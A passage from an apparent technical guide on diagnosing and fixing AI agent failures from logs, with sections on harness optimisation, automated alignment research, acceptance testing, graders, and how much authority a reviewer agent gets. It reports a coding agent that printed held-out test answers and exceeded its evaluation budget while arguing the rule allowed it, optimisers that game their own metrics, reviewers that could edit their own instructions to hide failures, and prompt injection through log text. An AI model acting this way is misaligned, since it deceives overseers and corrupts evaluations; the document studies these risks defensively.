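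|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out tasks | 60 | 100 | 90 | 34 |
| Original harness | 43.3% | 45.3% | 36.7% | 17.6% |
| GEPA | 46.7% | 46.7% | 37.4% | 19.6% |
| HarnessFix, prompts only | 50.6% | 48.3% | 37.4% | 18.6% |
| Meta-Harness | 56.7% | 54.7% | 40.4% | 23.5% |
| HarnessFix | 61.7% | 57.3% | 43.0% | 26.5% |

The two methods that can edit code are clearly ahead of the two that can't. The order of HarnessFix and Meta-Harness is less certain, since their gap on Terminal-Bench amounts to one task in 34. The paper reports p-values below 0.001, but these match a test that counts each of three runs on each benchmark as a separate win, and repeated runs on the same tasks aren't independent evidence. The methods differ more in token use. Meta-Harness used 64% to 101% more tokens than HarnessFix, while GEPA used about 40% fewer. A team whose agent has a simple harness and a poor prompt could reasonably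 start with GEPA.

### When the change is to the model's training

Some faults persist whatever the harness does. If the booking model agrees with every traveller who wrongly insists that a fare is refundable, the company might want to train the tendency away. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether AI agents could themselves find training methods that reduce such tendencies. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) had already introduced an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce safety failures with little human help.

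The August study covered ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and making claims that a source doesn't support. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read a shared survey of earlier research, proposed a method, trained a small open model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate evaluator. It then saw the score and tried again. On each benchmark $b$, the evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

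$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{\text{optimum}_b - \text{baseline}_b}$$

The overall score was the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so a method that brought no improvement on even a single benchmark scored zero overall. The agents never saw the test questions and weren't told that there was a further benchmark. A second model read their code and blocked methods that copied a stronger model's answers or used test data.

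For all ten faults, the method with the highest score also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Its best attempt scored 65% on an alignment audit, close to the released model's 72%.

Instruction-following fell as a side effect of all ten winning methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. For a booking agent, a drop that large could be worse than the original fault. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but with 200 to 300 questions per test it could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

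Anthropic's summary reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The human figure comes from 28 researchers with experience of these faults, who spent up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas in total, covering seven of the ten faults. They could not see scores and revise their ideas, while the agents could do so for two days. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore don't treat the two figures as directly comparable. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks and refine the methods that agents find.

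The study starts from benchmarks, so a reviewer that finds a new fault in its logs would first have to build a test for it. Many companies also rent their model and can't change its weights as these agents did. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model both to solve tasks and to edit its own harness, which removes the choice between levels. Its eight-billion-parameter model did about as well as Meta-Harness on text classification, without an outside coding agent.

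### How recommendations go wrong

A typical bad recommendation adds a sentence to the agent's instructions, often treating the symptom. The reviewer sees a false confirmation and recommends "never confirm a booking that isn't confirmed", which describes the failure without removing its cause. The agent in the Lisbon run already believed it was following such a rule.

Before recommending a new rule, the reviewer should search the agent's full prompt, including the tool descriptions, for one that already covers the same case, perhaps in different words. A second copy rarely does more than lengthen the prompt, as with the repeated patches in Trace2Skill. If the rule is already there, the reviewer should ask why it didn't work. The agent may have lacked the information to follow it, or another instruction may have contradicted it. Deleting or rewriting a sentence can be a better recommendation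 than adding one.

Other rules fit only the runs that the reviewer read. The rule "For flights to Lisbon, check the payment deadline" would pass a replay of the Lisbon run but would not help with a flight to Porto. Lee and colleagues searched their evolved harnesses for text copied from particular tasks, which catches the most obvious cases. A rule that contains no names can still be too narrow, or too broad, like the rule against empty spreadsheet cells in the Insights Generator's experiments. Before testing a rule, a reviewer can guard against both problems by writing down one case where it should apply and one where it should not.

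### A weak and a strong recommendation

For the cut-off "held" status in the invented company's week of runs, a weak recommendation might read: "The agent often tells travellers that a flight is booked when it isn't. Add to the instructions: IMPORTANT, always check the booking status carefully before confirming." This gives no count or examples, and it assumes the agent could see the status. It might help a little if it happened to make the agent call the status tool. But every run would carry the extra instruction and perhaps an extra call, and nobody could say afterwards what result would have counted as success.

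The strong version of the same invented recommendation takes up less than a page.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prevalence | The harness cut off a "held" status in 60 of 2,000 runs (3%). Of these, 48 failed (80%), compared with 152 of the other 1,940 (7.8%). |
| Cited runs | A list of all 60, with three to open first: the Lisbon run, a run where the traveller paid in time, and a run with a short response that the agent reported correctly. |
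| Suspected mechanism | The booking tool puts the status after two pages of fare rules, and the harness keeps only the first 1,000 characters. The model sees a reservation code and no status. A second possibility is that the model trusts any reservation code. |
| Exact edit | In the code that formats the booking tool's response, move the status and payment deadline above the fare rules. Leave the character limit and the agent's instructions unchanged. |
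| Predicted effect | The agent reports the hold and the deadline in nearly all such runs. Failures among them fall from 48 to between 5 and 20 a week. |
| What might get worse | The harness will cut off slightly more of the fare rules, so answers about baggage or refunds may suffer. The agent might treat "held" as a failure and book a second seat. Any program that expects the reservation code on the first line will break. |
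| How to undo it | Restore the previous version of that one file. The edit changes no stored data, but someone must check any duplicate bookings by hand. |

The lower end of the prediction assumes that the 60 affected runs would fail at the same 7.8% rate as the other runs, which would mean about 5 failures instead of 48. The reviewer sets the upper end at 20 because some travellers will still miss the deadline even when the agent tells them about it.

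The prediction also distinguishes between the two mechanisms. If the agent sees "held" at the top of the response and still announces a confirmed booking, the position of the status was not the main cause, and a clearer tool description or instruction becomes the better candidate. The reviewer has to write down the prediction before seeing any results, because otherwise it could call almost any outcome a success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner required the same order from their automated researchers. Each agent had to describe its method and reasons in a short paper, which the system froze before training began and published unchanged beside the score.

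## Testing a change before it is applied

If the strong recommendation for the invented booking agent is right, failures among the 60 affected runs will fall from 48 a week to between 5 and 20. But even a sensible edit can cause problems if it is applied without thorough testing. Kolesnikov (2026), in *From "Vibe Checks" to Continuous Evaluation*, says this usually happens in his own work on agents at Google. He adjusts a prompt until a question that failed gets a good answer, tries a few of his favourite prompts, and releases the new version. Users start to report problems less than 24 hours later.

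### What goes wrong without a test

In *VeRO*, Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues (2026) measured the damage on 89 command-line tasks. They had Claude Code improve an agent that solved 27 of the tasks, and repeated this three times with different budgets and ways of viewing the traces. They then ran each final version on all 89 tasks.

| Version | Solved | Newly solved | Newly failed |
|---|---|---|---|
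| Original | 27 | – | – |
| A | 30 | 10 | 7 |
| B | 27 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 33 | 12 | 6 |

Each of the three new versions failed about a quarter of the tasks that the original had solved. Some of this is chance, since the researchers ran each version only once. An agent that solves a task two times in three will fail one rerun in three even if nothing is edited. Three tasks failed under all three new versions. Ursekar and colleagues attribute these failures to shorter tool outputs and changed prompts, but the same result could occur if the original had solved those tasks by luck.

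Version B solved 9 of 20 tasks (45%) in an intermediate test during development, but only 30% of the full set, the same as the original. A version that solves 30% of tasks will solve at least 9 of a random 20 about one time in nine, so an agent that tries several versions on small subsets will soon see a score like that by chance.

A correct diagnosis didn't guarantee success either. In 11 of the original's failures, the harness had crashed because the model wrote a tool call as plain text instead of a structured object. Versions A and B handled this case without crashing, but only three of the 11 tasks succeeded under A and one under B. The others failed for different reasons that the crash had hidden.

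Version C shows why the total score can't confirm that an edit worked. It had similar guards in three places but not in the function that crashed, so all 11 crashes remained. It still had the highest score, which the paper attributes to shorter prompts and tool descriptions. A reader who saw only the total could have concluded that the crash fix worked.

A change can harm an agent only on tasks unlike those used to develop the change. In another VeRO experiment, an agent for research questions received a multi-step verification tool. Its score rose by 5.75 points on held-out questions from the difficult benchmark used for development, but fell by 17.8 points on simple factual questions, which didn't need the extra steps.

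An edit can reduce the error it targets and still make the agent worse. In *Trace-to-Architecture*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave a small model a fixed routine of reasoning, acting and observing for simulated science experiments. The share of runs with format errors fell from 13% to 3%, but the share that ended in a fatal mistake rose from 29% to 62%. In more than 60% of the additional failures, the agent made progress earlier than before and then took an irreversible wrong action.

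Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose the travel company accepts ten edits, each of which breaks 0.5% of the bookings that used to work. One extra failure in a 200-task test would probably go unnoticed, but together the edits would break about 5% of those bookings. The company should therefore sometimes compare the current version with a much older one, as well as with its predecessor. New instructions can also conflict with existing ones. Microsoft's guidance on agent evaluation gives an example in which accuracy improves but tone gets worse, possibly because new instructions on accuracy have crowded out those on tone.

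In all these studies, a researcher or a separate agent made the changes. If an agent edits its own harness, a bad edit can also impair its ability to repair the damage. According to VeRO's literature review, agents in a 2025 study by Robeyns and colleagues improved themselves, but the improvements were difficult to stabilise.

### An acceptance procedure

These failures suggest a test with several parts. For the invented edit, which moves the booking status above the fare rules, it would go as follows:

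1. **Write the plan.** Before running anything, list the target failures, the tasks that must keep working, the evidence that the edit took effect, and the results that would lead to rejection.
2. **Replay the target failures.** Run the 48 failed requests with a "held" status in a simulated booking system, using both the old and the new version, since some failures would disappear on any rerun.
3. **Rerun tasks that used to succeed.** Include those most exposed to the edit, such as the 12 successful runs with a "held" status and questions about baggage or refunds, along with a random sample of ordinary bookings.
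4. **Confirm that the edit took effect.** Check that the text the model received in each replay had the status above the fare rules.
5. **Score both versions on held-out tasks.** Neither the reviewer nor the author of the edit should have seen these.
6. **Release the change to a small share of traffic.** Choose the travellers at random and keep the old version running for the rest.
7. **Watch both groups.** Use the measures and limits from the plan.
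8. **Undo the change if it crosses a limit.** Keep the previous version ready to restore.

The results of steps 2 to 4 have to be read together.

| Did the edit take effect? | Target failures | Tasks that used to succeed | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any result | Any result | Find out why the edit didn't run, since this was no test of it |
| Yes | Unchanged | Unchanged | Return to the diagnosis |
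| Yes | Fewer | Unchanged | Continue to the held-out tasks |
| Yes | Fewer | More failures | Narrow the edit, or decide whether the trade is worthwhile |
| Yes | Unchanged | More failures | Withdraw the edit |

Microsoft gives similar advice. It says that a flat score after a change may mean the team misidentified the root cause, and it recommends rolling back a change that lowers the score before investigating why.

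### Trace-to-Architecture's three checks

Trace-to-Architecture builds steps 2 to 4 into an automated loop. A task agent attempts a set of tasks, and a development agent (Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code) groups the failures, diagnoses them and edits the harness. Before testing an edit, it writes down conditions of three kinds:

- The target tasks must improve by a stated amount.
- Selected tasks that currently succeed must still succeed.
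- The records must show that the edit was triggered, for example because new guidance appeared in the model's input.

Each condition $v$ in the plan $\mathcal{V}$ gets a 1 if the records from the old and new harness satisfy it and a 0 otherwise. Missing evidence counts as 0. The development agent accepts the edit only if

$$a = \bigwedge_{v \in \mathcal{V}} v(\text{new records}, \text{old records}) = 1$$

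so a large gain on the target tasks can't make up for a failed condition elsewhere.

In some science tasks, the task agent had to choose an animal by its life span, such as the one with the shortest. A wrong choice ends the task with a score of −100. The development agent wrote reference cards with typical life spans, and two target tasks went from −100 to 100. But a protected task fell from 100 to −100 because the task agent picked a frog egg (six years) over a baby mouse (four years). The development agent added that comparison to the card as an example, but the task still failed in a later round.

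The development agent then stopped adding text. The next version of the harness ranked the observed animals by life span, put the ranking in the model's input, and included a rule to block wrong choices. All six life-span tasks scored 100, and the ranking was present every time. The blocking rule never fired because the task agent made no wrong choices. The development agent did not accept the version, because the plan required at least one of two new blocking rules to fire and because two protected tasks of other kinds had failed.

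It later accepted the same code after a new test on 52 task variants that nobody had run before. Passing on new tasks is good evidence, but the number of attempts needs a limit, because a bad edit with a 20% chance of passing each test by luck has a 67% chance of passing at least one of five. Wang and colleagues also point out that although the version passed as a whole, the blocking rule for life spans remained unverified.

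A second case shows how to test two edits separately. One candidate raised the number of household tasks completed from 85 to 98 out of 120, but 17 tasks that used to succeed now failed. The development agent revised some checks on the agent's actions, then ran 32 tasks with the checks alone, with a new set of reference cards alone, with both, and with neither. The checks alone raised the number completed from 21 to 31 in both repetitions. With both edits, the agent completed 31 tasks in one repetition and 30 in the other. The development agent kept the checks and dropped the cards.

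Wang and colleagues compared the finished harnesses with those from six other methods on household tasks, science experiments and tasks in simulated apps. The scores below are averages over the three environments.

| Task agent | Minimal prompt | Strongest rival | Trace-to-Architecture | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 48.7 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.0 | 84.6 | 90.8 | 6.2 |
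| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.8 | 38.9 | 69.2 | 30.3 |

Trace-to-Architecture did not lead in every comparison. With DeepSeek, it scored 2.0 points below GEPA on the harder app tasks and 1.7 points below Meta-Harness on one set of household tasks. The researchers evaluated each finished harness three times but developed it only once, so the small spread in their main results doesn't show how much scores would vary if development were repeated.

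Trace-to-Architecture repeated the development in a separate experiment on the science tasks. Replacing Meta-Harness's revision instructions with Trace-to-Architecture's raised Meta-Harness's mean score by 21.6 points to 52.6, and all three development runs with the new instructions beat all three with the old ones. This is good evidence for the instructions as a whole, but not for the three checks, because the new instructions also told the development agent to group and diagnose failures, and Meta-Harness's outer program still selected the version with the highest score on the development tasks. The complete Trace-to-Architecture system scored 84.6, but it also differed in software version, settings and session length.

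Other systems use looser acceptance rules. According to the paper's comparison, Self-Harness accepts a change if the number of successes rises on at least one of two task sets and falls on neither. EvolveNet accepts a change if the gains in validation at least match the regressions. If scores vary at random, a change with no effect would pass Self-Harness's rule roughly a quarter of the time and EvolveNet's about half the time.

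### How many runs a test needs

Suppose the travel company tests an edit on 200 tasks per version, and the success rate rises from 90% to 93%. If the two versions receive different tasks, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200} + \frac{0.93 \times 0.07}{200}} \approx 0.028$$

or 2.8 points, almost as large as the gain itself. An edit with no effect would produce a gap of three points or more, in one direction or the other, about 28% of the time.

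To have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of this size, with a 5% threshold for false alarms, the company would need

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, (0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.93 \times 0.07)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}350$$

runs per version. With 200 runs per version, its chance is only about 19%. Large tests can also be expensive. Ursekar and colleagues paid about $180 to run their command-line agent once on all 89 tasks, and at that price 2,700 runs would cost around $5,500.

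The company can test the edit to the booking tool with fewer runs. The edit affects only 3% of runs, so even if it works as predicted, the overall success rate will rise by 1.4 to 2.2 points. Detecting the larger of those gains in ordinary traffic would take about 2,750 runs per version. Among the affected bookings, though, the failure rate should fall from 80% to 33% or less, and by the same formula, about 14 runs per version are enough to detect that. Replaying the target failures can therefore measure the benefit with fairly few runs, so the larger test is needed mainly to check for harm.

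Giving both versions the same tasks also helps. The company can then ignore tasks with the same result under both versions and compare the number that got better, $b$, with the number that got worse, $c$. For $n$ tasks, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

$$\text{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The next table assumes the same three-point gain.

| Tasks whose result changes | Standard error with 200 tasks | Tasks needed for an 80% chance |
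|---|---|---|
| 15.6% (the two results are unrelated) | 2.8 points | 1,350 |
| 9% (12 better, 6 worse) | 2.1 points | 780 |
| 5% (8 better, 2 worse) | 1.6 points | 430 |

Pairing helps most if the agent behaves consistently and the edit affects few tasks. VeRO's version C had the same split as the middle row, with 12 tasks better and 6 worse. An edit with no effect would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time, so even the best of the three versions may not have been a real improvement.

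Randomness also makes regressions harder to detect. If the booking agent completes each of 20 protected tasks 95% of the time, all 20 will succeed in a single rerun only 36% of the time, even if the edit is harmless. A strict rule against any regression would therefore reject many good edits. Running each task three times and counting a regression only if at least two attempts fail would raise a harmless edit's chance of passing to about 86%. Microsoft recommends at least three runs per iteration when scores fluctuate by more than 10%. Repeating the same tasks can't show how the agent will do on different ones, so the company also needs a variety of tasks.

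The company also has to account for the number of edits it tries. Suppose it tests ten useless edits on 200 runs each, with a true success rate of 90%. Each score has a standard error of 2.1 points, and the highest of ten independent scores is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true rate:

$$1.54 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10}{200}} \approx 0.033$$

The best of the ten edits will therefore appear to improve the agent by about 3.3 points, even though none of them has any effect. Testing all ten on the same tasks reduces this false gain but doesn't remove it. Retesting the best edit on new tasks corrects the error, because its expected gain there is zero. The Insights Generator's results on long professional tasks showed that a single validation set can be a poor guide to which version is best.

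### What a replay of 32 sessions can show

InfoQ's *Google Open Sources Ambient Quality Agent (AQuA)* (2026) reports a much smaller test. AQuA analyses an agent's production sessions, verifies recurring failure patterns and looks for their causes in a snapshot of the deployed code. In a replay of 32 sessions after developers changed the prompts, the number that skipped seat selection fell from 15 to 2, and the number that omitted a dietary preference fell from 7 to 0.

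The drop in bypasses is too large to be ordinary noise. Even in the least favourable case, where all 15 original bypasses disappeared and two new ones appeared in other sessions, an edit with no effect would produce a split that uneven only about once in 400 tries. For the dietary omissions, the figure is about once in 64. But if developers chose the sessions because they contained these faults, some of the faults would have disappeared on any rerun, and only a replay with the old prompts could show how many.

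Even with a fair sample, the remaining fault rates are very uncertain. Two bypasses in 32 sessions are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 21%, and zero omissions in 32 sessions are compatible with a rate as high as 9%. The replay could also easily miss a side effect. If the new prompts caused a serious problem in one session out of 50, there would be a 52% chance that it appeared in none of the 32 sessions.

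Replaying the sessions that helped diagnose a fault doesn't show how well the fix works on new sessions, and counting bypasses doesn't show whether users got what they wanted. In the invented travel company's data, skipping seat selection had little or no connection with failed bookings, so the same improvement there might save hardly any trips. For AQuA, 32 sessions were enough to justify a larger test of the new prompts.

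### Separating the proposer from the grader

An agent that proposes a change shouldn't decide whether the change worked. It has already settled on an explanation, and if its task is to raise a score, it can do so by changing the test instead of the agent. *Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes how Google separates the two roles. A coding agent runs the reviewed agent on test cases, reads the failures and proposes a fix, but a separate evaluation service scores the result. Melnyk and Dai warn that an optimiser that grades its own work "learns to game the metric instead of improving the agent".

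Instructions alone are not enough to maintain this separation. Ursekar and colleagues had Claude Code improve an agent that answers science questions. The rules limited it to eight evaluations on the training questions and told it not to look at the test questions, but the software did not enforce them. The coding agent printed test questions with their correct answers more than once, first while checking the dataset's structure. It also counted nine separate evaluations on the training questions, one over the limit, and argued that one of them could count as shared. A judge model flagged ten violations, but six referred to the same overrun. This was a single run, but it shows that a capable coding agent can break an evaluation rule while citing it.

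VeRO enforces such limits in software. It is a test bed for agents that optimise other agents, and it sets them the problem

$$\max_A \; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\text{score of agent } A \text{ on held-out tasks}\bigr] \quad \text{subject to} \quad n \le B$$

where $n$ is the number of evaluations used and $B$ is the limit. The optimising agent can edit only permitted files and can't open the test tasks. VeRO saves every edit as a separate version, and it refuses further evaluations once the budget runs out. With a budget of eight evaluations, eight kinds of optimiser raised an average score of 50% on five benchmarks to between 52% and 61%. Nearly all the gains came from tasks that involve tools or looking up facts, with little or no improvement on mathematics and science questions.

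Trace-to-Architecture is less strict, because its development agent both writes the acceptance conditions and judges whether the records satisfy them, without review by a researcher. The final scores in the paper don't depend on those judgments, because the environments scored the test tasks. But a company that copied the method would want a program or a separate grader to apply the conditions.

Google's arrangement also gives the agent that writes the fix some control over the test. In Melnyk and Dai's main example, the coding agent tests whether a travel agent respects changes that a user makes partway through a conversation. The coding agent chooses the measure, writes the grading rubric and has a simulator generate 25 scenarios. A developer approves its plan and another service does the scoring, but the coding agent could still propose a test that its later fix would pass easily.

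After a three-sentence addition to the travel agent's instructions, the share of ignored changes fell from 21% to 5%. The post mentions four failures in the first round, so the count probably fell from four to one out of about 19 relevant conversations. Even if three conversations improved and none got worse, a split that uneven would occur by chance 25% of the time. The second round also reused the evaluation that had revealed the fault, with no held-out scenarios.

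The evaluation service itself uses language models to generate criteria for each conversation and check the trace against them, taking a majority vote over several samples. Melnyk and Dai call the scores a directional signal and trust the difference between two runs' scores more than either score alone. In their example, one grader marked legitimate tool calls as forbidden because it hadn't received the tool descriptions.

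A difference in scores between the old and new versions is reliable only if the grader makes the same errors on both. Suppose the invented booking agent fails 10% of the time before and after an edit, and the grader correctly passes every successful run. But the grader also mistakenly passes 30% of the old version's failures and 50% of the new version's, because the new version writes more confidently. The apparent failure rate would drop from 7% to 5% even though the agent had not improved.

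A model-based grader may also accept the agent's own claims. Google's *Agent and Model Evaluations in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Are Now GA* describes a Task Success grader that relies on observable outcomes and confirmations in the agent's responses. In the Lisbon run, the agent confirmed a booking that soon expired. In another of Melnyk and Dai's examples, a new instruction raised the share of responses that ended with a list of the tools used, from 0% to 96%. These figures count every response that ends with such a list, even if the list is wrong.

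The company should score both versions against the final state of its booking database where it can. For qualities that only a reader can judge, it can mix responses from the two versions and have a person grade a sample without knowing which version wrote each one. Comparing those grades with the model-based grader's also reveals whether that grader favours one version.

### Releasing the change to a few users

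A simulated test can't include every kind of request, so the travel company might next give the new version to 10% of its travellers. It should randomly assign travellers, rather than individual runs, so that nobody switches versions halfway through a trip. It should also compare the two groups over the same days, because prices and demand change from week to week.

About 200 of the week's 2,000 runs would then use the new version. If its failure rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the difference would be more than three standard errors, and the company would probably notice within the week. A rise from 10% to 12% would be less than one standard error and could easily go unnoticed. A small release therefore protects well against serious damage but can miss slight damage.

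The company would also need roughly three weeks to see whether runs involving a "held" status failed less often, as predicted, because only about six of the 200 runs would involve that status. A risk noted in the recommendation is that the agent might treat "held" as a failure and book a second seat. The company should stop the release as soon as it finds one duplicate booking with that cause.

Google uses the same metrics before launch and on live traffic, because an agent that has passed every test can still drift. One possible reason is a change of model. Ursekar and colleagues tested edits developed for GPT-4.1 mini on other models. One set of edits for retail customer service raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score by 22 points, while another for research questions lowered Gemini Flash's by 6. The company should therefore repeat the acceptance tests whenever it switches models, even if the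 harness has not changed.

Undoing a change is simple only if later changes don't depend on it. Suppose the new booking tool puts a status line at the top of its response, and the company then adds an instruction that refers to that line. If the company restores the old tool, the agent will look for a line that isn't there. After a rollback, the company should rerun the protected tasks on the resulting combination of tools and instructions, and add the failure that prompted the rollback to the tests for the next edit.

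## Deciding who may apply a change and guarding against the reviewer's own faults

Once a change has passed its tests, the invented travel company could have an engineer apply it to the live agent or let the reviewer do it. The choice can depend on the kind of change, including how far a mistake would spread and how easily the company could undo it.

### Five degrees of authority

| What the reviewer may do | How far a mistake spreads | What it takes to undo |
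|---|---|---|
| Report only | To whoever reads the report and believes it | Ignoring the report |
| Open a ticket | To the team's queue, and to any person or agent that starts work from it | Closing the ticket and stopping the work |
| Draft a change for approval | To the approver's time, and to every run if the approver misses the mistake | Declining the draft |
| Apply reversible changes | To every run between the change and its reversal | Restoring the old version, then repairing what those runs did |
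| Apply anything | To the whole system, including permissions, backups and the logs | Possibly more than anyone can do |

In the fourth row, "reversible" refers only to the edit, not its effects. Suppose the reviewer applies an edit that breaks 5% of bookings, and the company takes three days to notice. At 2,000 runs a week, about 43 travellers lose their trips. The company can restore the old file in a minute, but that won't recover the lost bookings.

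*My pipeline inspector got hands* (Seifert, 2026) describes an agent that moved from the first row to the fourth. At first it only read the logs of failed data-processing jobs and wrote a diagnosis. Now it can also retry a job once, or edit the code, deploy it, run the job again and undo everything if that run fails. This limits the damage from an edit that makes the job crash, but an edit that lets the job finish with wrong data would presumably not be undone.

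### PostHog's review loops

PostHog, which sells software for analysing how people use products, reviews its own product with scheduled agents called scouts. One scout reads complaints that other agents file when they have trouble with PostHog's tools. At 11:28 UTC on 28 August 2026, a customer's agent reported that it had no proper way to define an event before any data arrived. Within about five minutes, the scout had checked for duplicates and filed a report, and eight minutes later another agent had opened a pull request. The first version needed several rounds of review with AI tools before an employee approved the fix at 14:22. It was live by 18:56. The scout also keeps notes on what the team shipped so it can later check whether a fix worked.

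For code, PostHog stops at the third degree. PostHog's *The self-improving loop* says pull requests are off by default, and PostHog's *Self-driving FAQ* says the agents work on a copy of the code and can't merge their own changes. The FAQ also claims that the loop catches wrong changes after a merge by measuring whether the targeted metric moved and checking the fix again later, but it doesn't report how often this works.

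PostHog's *Scouts* describes giving scouts more authority over other objects, such as dashboards or alerts. A scout's author or an administrator can grant write access to one kind of object at a time. Write access is off by default, and a log records every grant and change. But a grant covers every object of that kind in the project, and nobody can restore a deleted alert. A company also has to consider what a scout's actions may trigger. A scout with access to support tickets can't write to customers, but changing a ticket's status may start a workflow that writes to them.

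One of these grants covers skills, the files that contain the scouts' own instructions. PostHog lists scouts that fix their own instructions among the loops it uses, and its *What is a Scout?* mentions another scout that looks for miscalibrated or broken scouts. Self-editing is convenient when someone has only renamed a data field. But if the travel company's reviewer added "short holds are normal" to its instructions, it would stop reporting failures like the Lisbon one, and the lack of reports would look the same as if the failures had stopped.

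Warp, which makes a development environment for programmers, has a scheduled agent that reads people's comments on another agent's work and proposes a small edit to that agent's instructions (Segner, 2026, *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude*). A person then decides whether to merge the edit. The travel company should require the same approval for any edit to the reviewer's own instructions, however small, because the agent that would normally catch a mistake is the one being changed.

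### Whether a person must sign the diagnosis

In PostHog's loop, a person may not see a problem until one agent has named its cause and another has written the fix. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, wants a person to decide the cause whenever the decision has serious consequences. Agents may rank suspected steps and collect evidence, but a named person should sign any conclusion about the cause that changes the repair, assigns responsibility or alters how an evaluation is interpreted. The signed record should include the evidence, the alternatives considered and how confident the person is. If the evidence doesn't separate the possible causes, the person should leave the case unresolved.

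Jarmak's argument relies partly on the poor results of automated failure attribution in 2025, which Jarmak calls a snapshot. Newer models do better, which weakens the argument but doesn't defeat it, since they still miss the labelled step about half the time even on short logs.

People are slow and often unsure too. At the pace of the Who&When experts, labelling the travel company's 200 weekly failures would take 90 hours a week. Jarmak wouldn't require people to label them all, and would let minor failures keep a tentative automated label. The better argument for a signature is responsibility, because it identifies somebody who had the power to reject the diagnosis and can explain why they didn't.

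The disagreement matters less for faults that anyone can check in the code. In June 2026, an agent complained that one of PostHog's tools offered a refresh setting but silently ignored it. According to PostHog, the investigating agent traced the problem to a field that the software treated as read-only. An approver could read that line of code and see whether the diagnosis was right. If the travel company's reviewer claims that the booking agent "trusts reservation codes too readily", the approver has no line of code to check. Approving a new instruction based on that claim means approving the diagnosis too, so the approval form should have a separate question for each.

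### Earning more authority

Jarmak recommends widening an agent's authority for one class of action at a time, because hundreds of successful service restarts don't show that an agent can safely change passwords. The approval rate alone is a poor guide. If someone approves every database query an agent proposes, but only after correcting which customer it applies to, the approval rate is 100% even though every query would have been wrong without supervision. The company should therefore measure the share of all proposals, including rejected and unanswered ones, that people approve without modification, and track what happened after each change.

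Jarmak cites a practitioner's suggestion that a 95% rate of unmodified approvals could justify giving an agent more authority, but notes that no measurement supports that cutoff. The number of cases matters as much as the rate. Nine unmodified approvals out of ten give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 60% to 98%, while 90 out of 100 give roughly 83% to 94%.

A perfect record also says little about rare disasters. After $n$ independent changes without serious harm, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about

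$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so the travel company would need about 300 clean changes to show that the rate is below 1%. At two changes a week, that would take almost three years, and a new model or prompt would make the old record less relevant. Some actions can't realistically earn autonomy this way. Jarmak keeps a permanent approval requirement for irreversible and far-reaching ones, which at the travel company would include changing refund rules, widening permissions and deleting logs.

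### Blind spots shared with the reviewed agent

A reviewer that uses the same model as the agent it reviews may judge the agent's mistakes to be reasonable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that LLM judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled the judges' own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy.

Using a model from a different family should reduce this preference and catch mistakes peculiar to one family, but it doesn't make the two models independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. A shared developer or architecture increased the overlap, but larger and more accurate models also made similar errors when they shared neither.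 Neither paper studied reviewers of agent logs, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

Suppose each of two reviewers misses 30 of 100 faults. If their errors are independent, about 9 faults escape both. If their errors are correlated, so that the second reviewer misses 70% of the faults the first one missed, 21 escape. The second reviewer is still useful, but much less so than if the errors were independent.

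Using reviewers from different model families doesn't help when the evidence is missing. If the log has no status line and the reviewers can't access the booking database, ten different models could all wrongly agree that the Lisbon flight was booked. Jarmak treats agreement between automated readers as a reason to look at a case, not as a conclusion about its cause.

### Bad citations and thin samples

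A reviewer can also cite evidence that doesn't exist. The Insights Generator's reports contained inexact quotations and, on a small budget, run numbers that didn't exist. A program can catch both problems before anyone reads the report by looking up each run and searching it for the quoted words. Someone still has to judge whether a genuine quotation supports the claim, because the quoted line may itself be false, as "the code confirms the booking" is in the Lisbon trace.

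Reports based on a few cases can sound as certain as reports based on hundreds. PostHog instructs its scouts to hold back weak findings. A scout that reads public comments did not report a single post claiming that PostHog was down, but it did report complaints about price when several people made them independently. The scout saves weaker findings with a note on what would justify reporting them, such as a second person with the same problem. PostHog describes this as a convention, not a hard limit, so a scout could still report a finding based on one case.

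Confidence scores also need checking. The scout that reported the ignored refresh setting gave its finding a confidence of 0.74. That score is informative only if about 74% of findings with similar scores prove correct. A company can check this by recording whether each finding proved correct.

### Hostile text and private data in logs

A booking agent's log contains text from travellers, airlines and web pages. Some of it might include instructions to an AI reader, such as to mark the run as successful or to recommend wider permissions. The reviewer receives these along with its real instructions and may follow them, a problem researchers call prompt injection.

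In the June example from PostHog's loop, the scout copied the complaining agent's suggested fix word for word into its finding, and another agent later wrote the code. The complaint was genuine, and the investigation checked it against the code. But text from an outsider had still reached an agent that could draft changes, so the later checks and the human decision to merge are very important.

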